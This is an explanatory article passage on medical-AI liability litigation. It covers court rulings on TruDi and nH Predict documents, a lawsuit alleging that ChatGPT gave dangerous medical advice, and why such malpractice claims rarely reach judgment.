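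On September 21, 2026, a Texas appeals court rejected Acclarent's petition in a dispute over document redactions in one of the lawsuits, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟*. The ruling did not address whether TruDi caused the injury, but access to a company's internal documents can matter a great deal to patients who must identify a specific defect. In March 2026, a federal court in Minnesota similarly ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over some documents about nH Predict, an algorithm that the plaintiffs say it used to stop paying for patients' care. That case concerns insurance coverage, so it will reveal little about doctors who follow treatment advice.

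Some patients are suing over advice that no clinician saw. Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, sued OpenAI in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT advised him to stay home and limit his movement when he had dizzy spells. He then nearly died of a blood clot in his lungs, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT's advice kept man from seeking medical treatment for dangerous condition* (2026). OpenAI responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never replace medical care. The company can't argue, as makers of decision-support systems do, that a trained professional made the final decision, so a ruling for Winters might not help a patient whose doctor had used the same model.

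### Why there are so few rulings

Most American malpractice claims end in a settlement. A claim for $1 million with a 60 percent chance of success is worth about $600,000 before legal costs. If both sides estimate the chances similarly, they can avoid the expense of a trial by agreeing on a sum near that figure. The terms usually stay private and no court explains who was at fault, so other patients, doctors and hospitals learn little from the case.

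Claims tend to reach a judgment when the two sides disagree about the likely result or one of them refuses to compromise. Because these claims are not a random sample of all claims, counting wins and losses among published decisions would be a poor way to estimate a doctor's risk.

Online mock-jury experiments could influence settlements and hospital policy before any court has tested the experiments' assumptions. If lawyers expect jurors to punish a doctor for overriding a correct alert, they will demand more money in those cases. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author of the *Nature Health* study, thinks the results could help hospitals decide whether to settle, which AI products to buy, and how doctors should use them.

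Court cases take years. Sampson died in October 2015, and the Alabama Supreme Court sent part of the lawsuit back to the lower court more than seven and a half years later. At that pace, an appeal over advice a language model gave in 2026 would end in 2034, long after hospitals had replaced the model.
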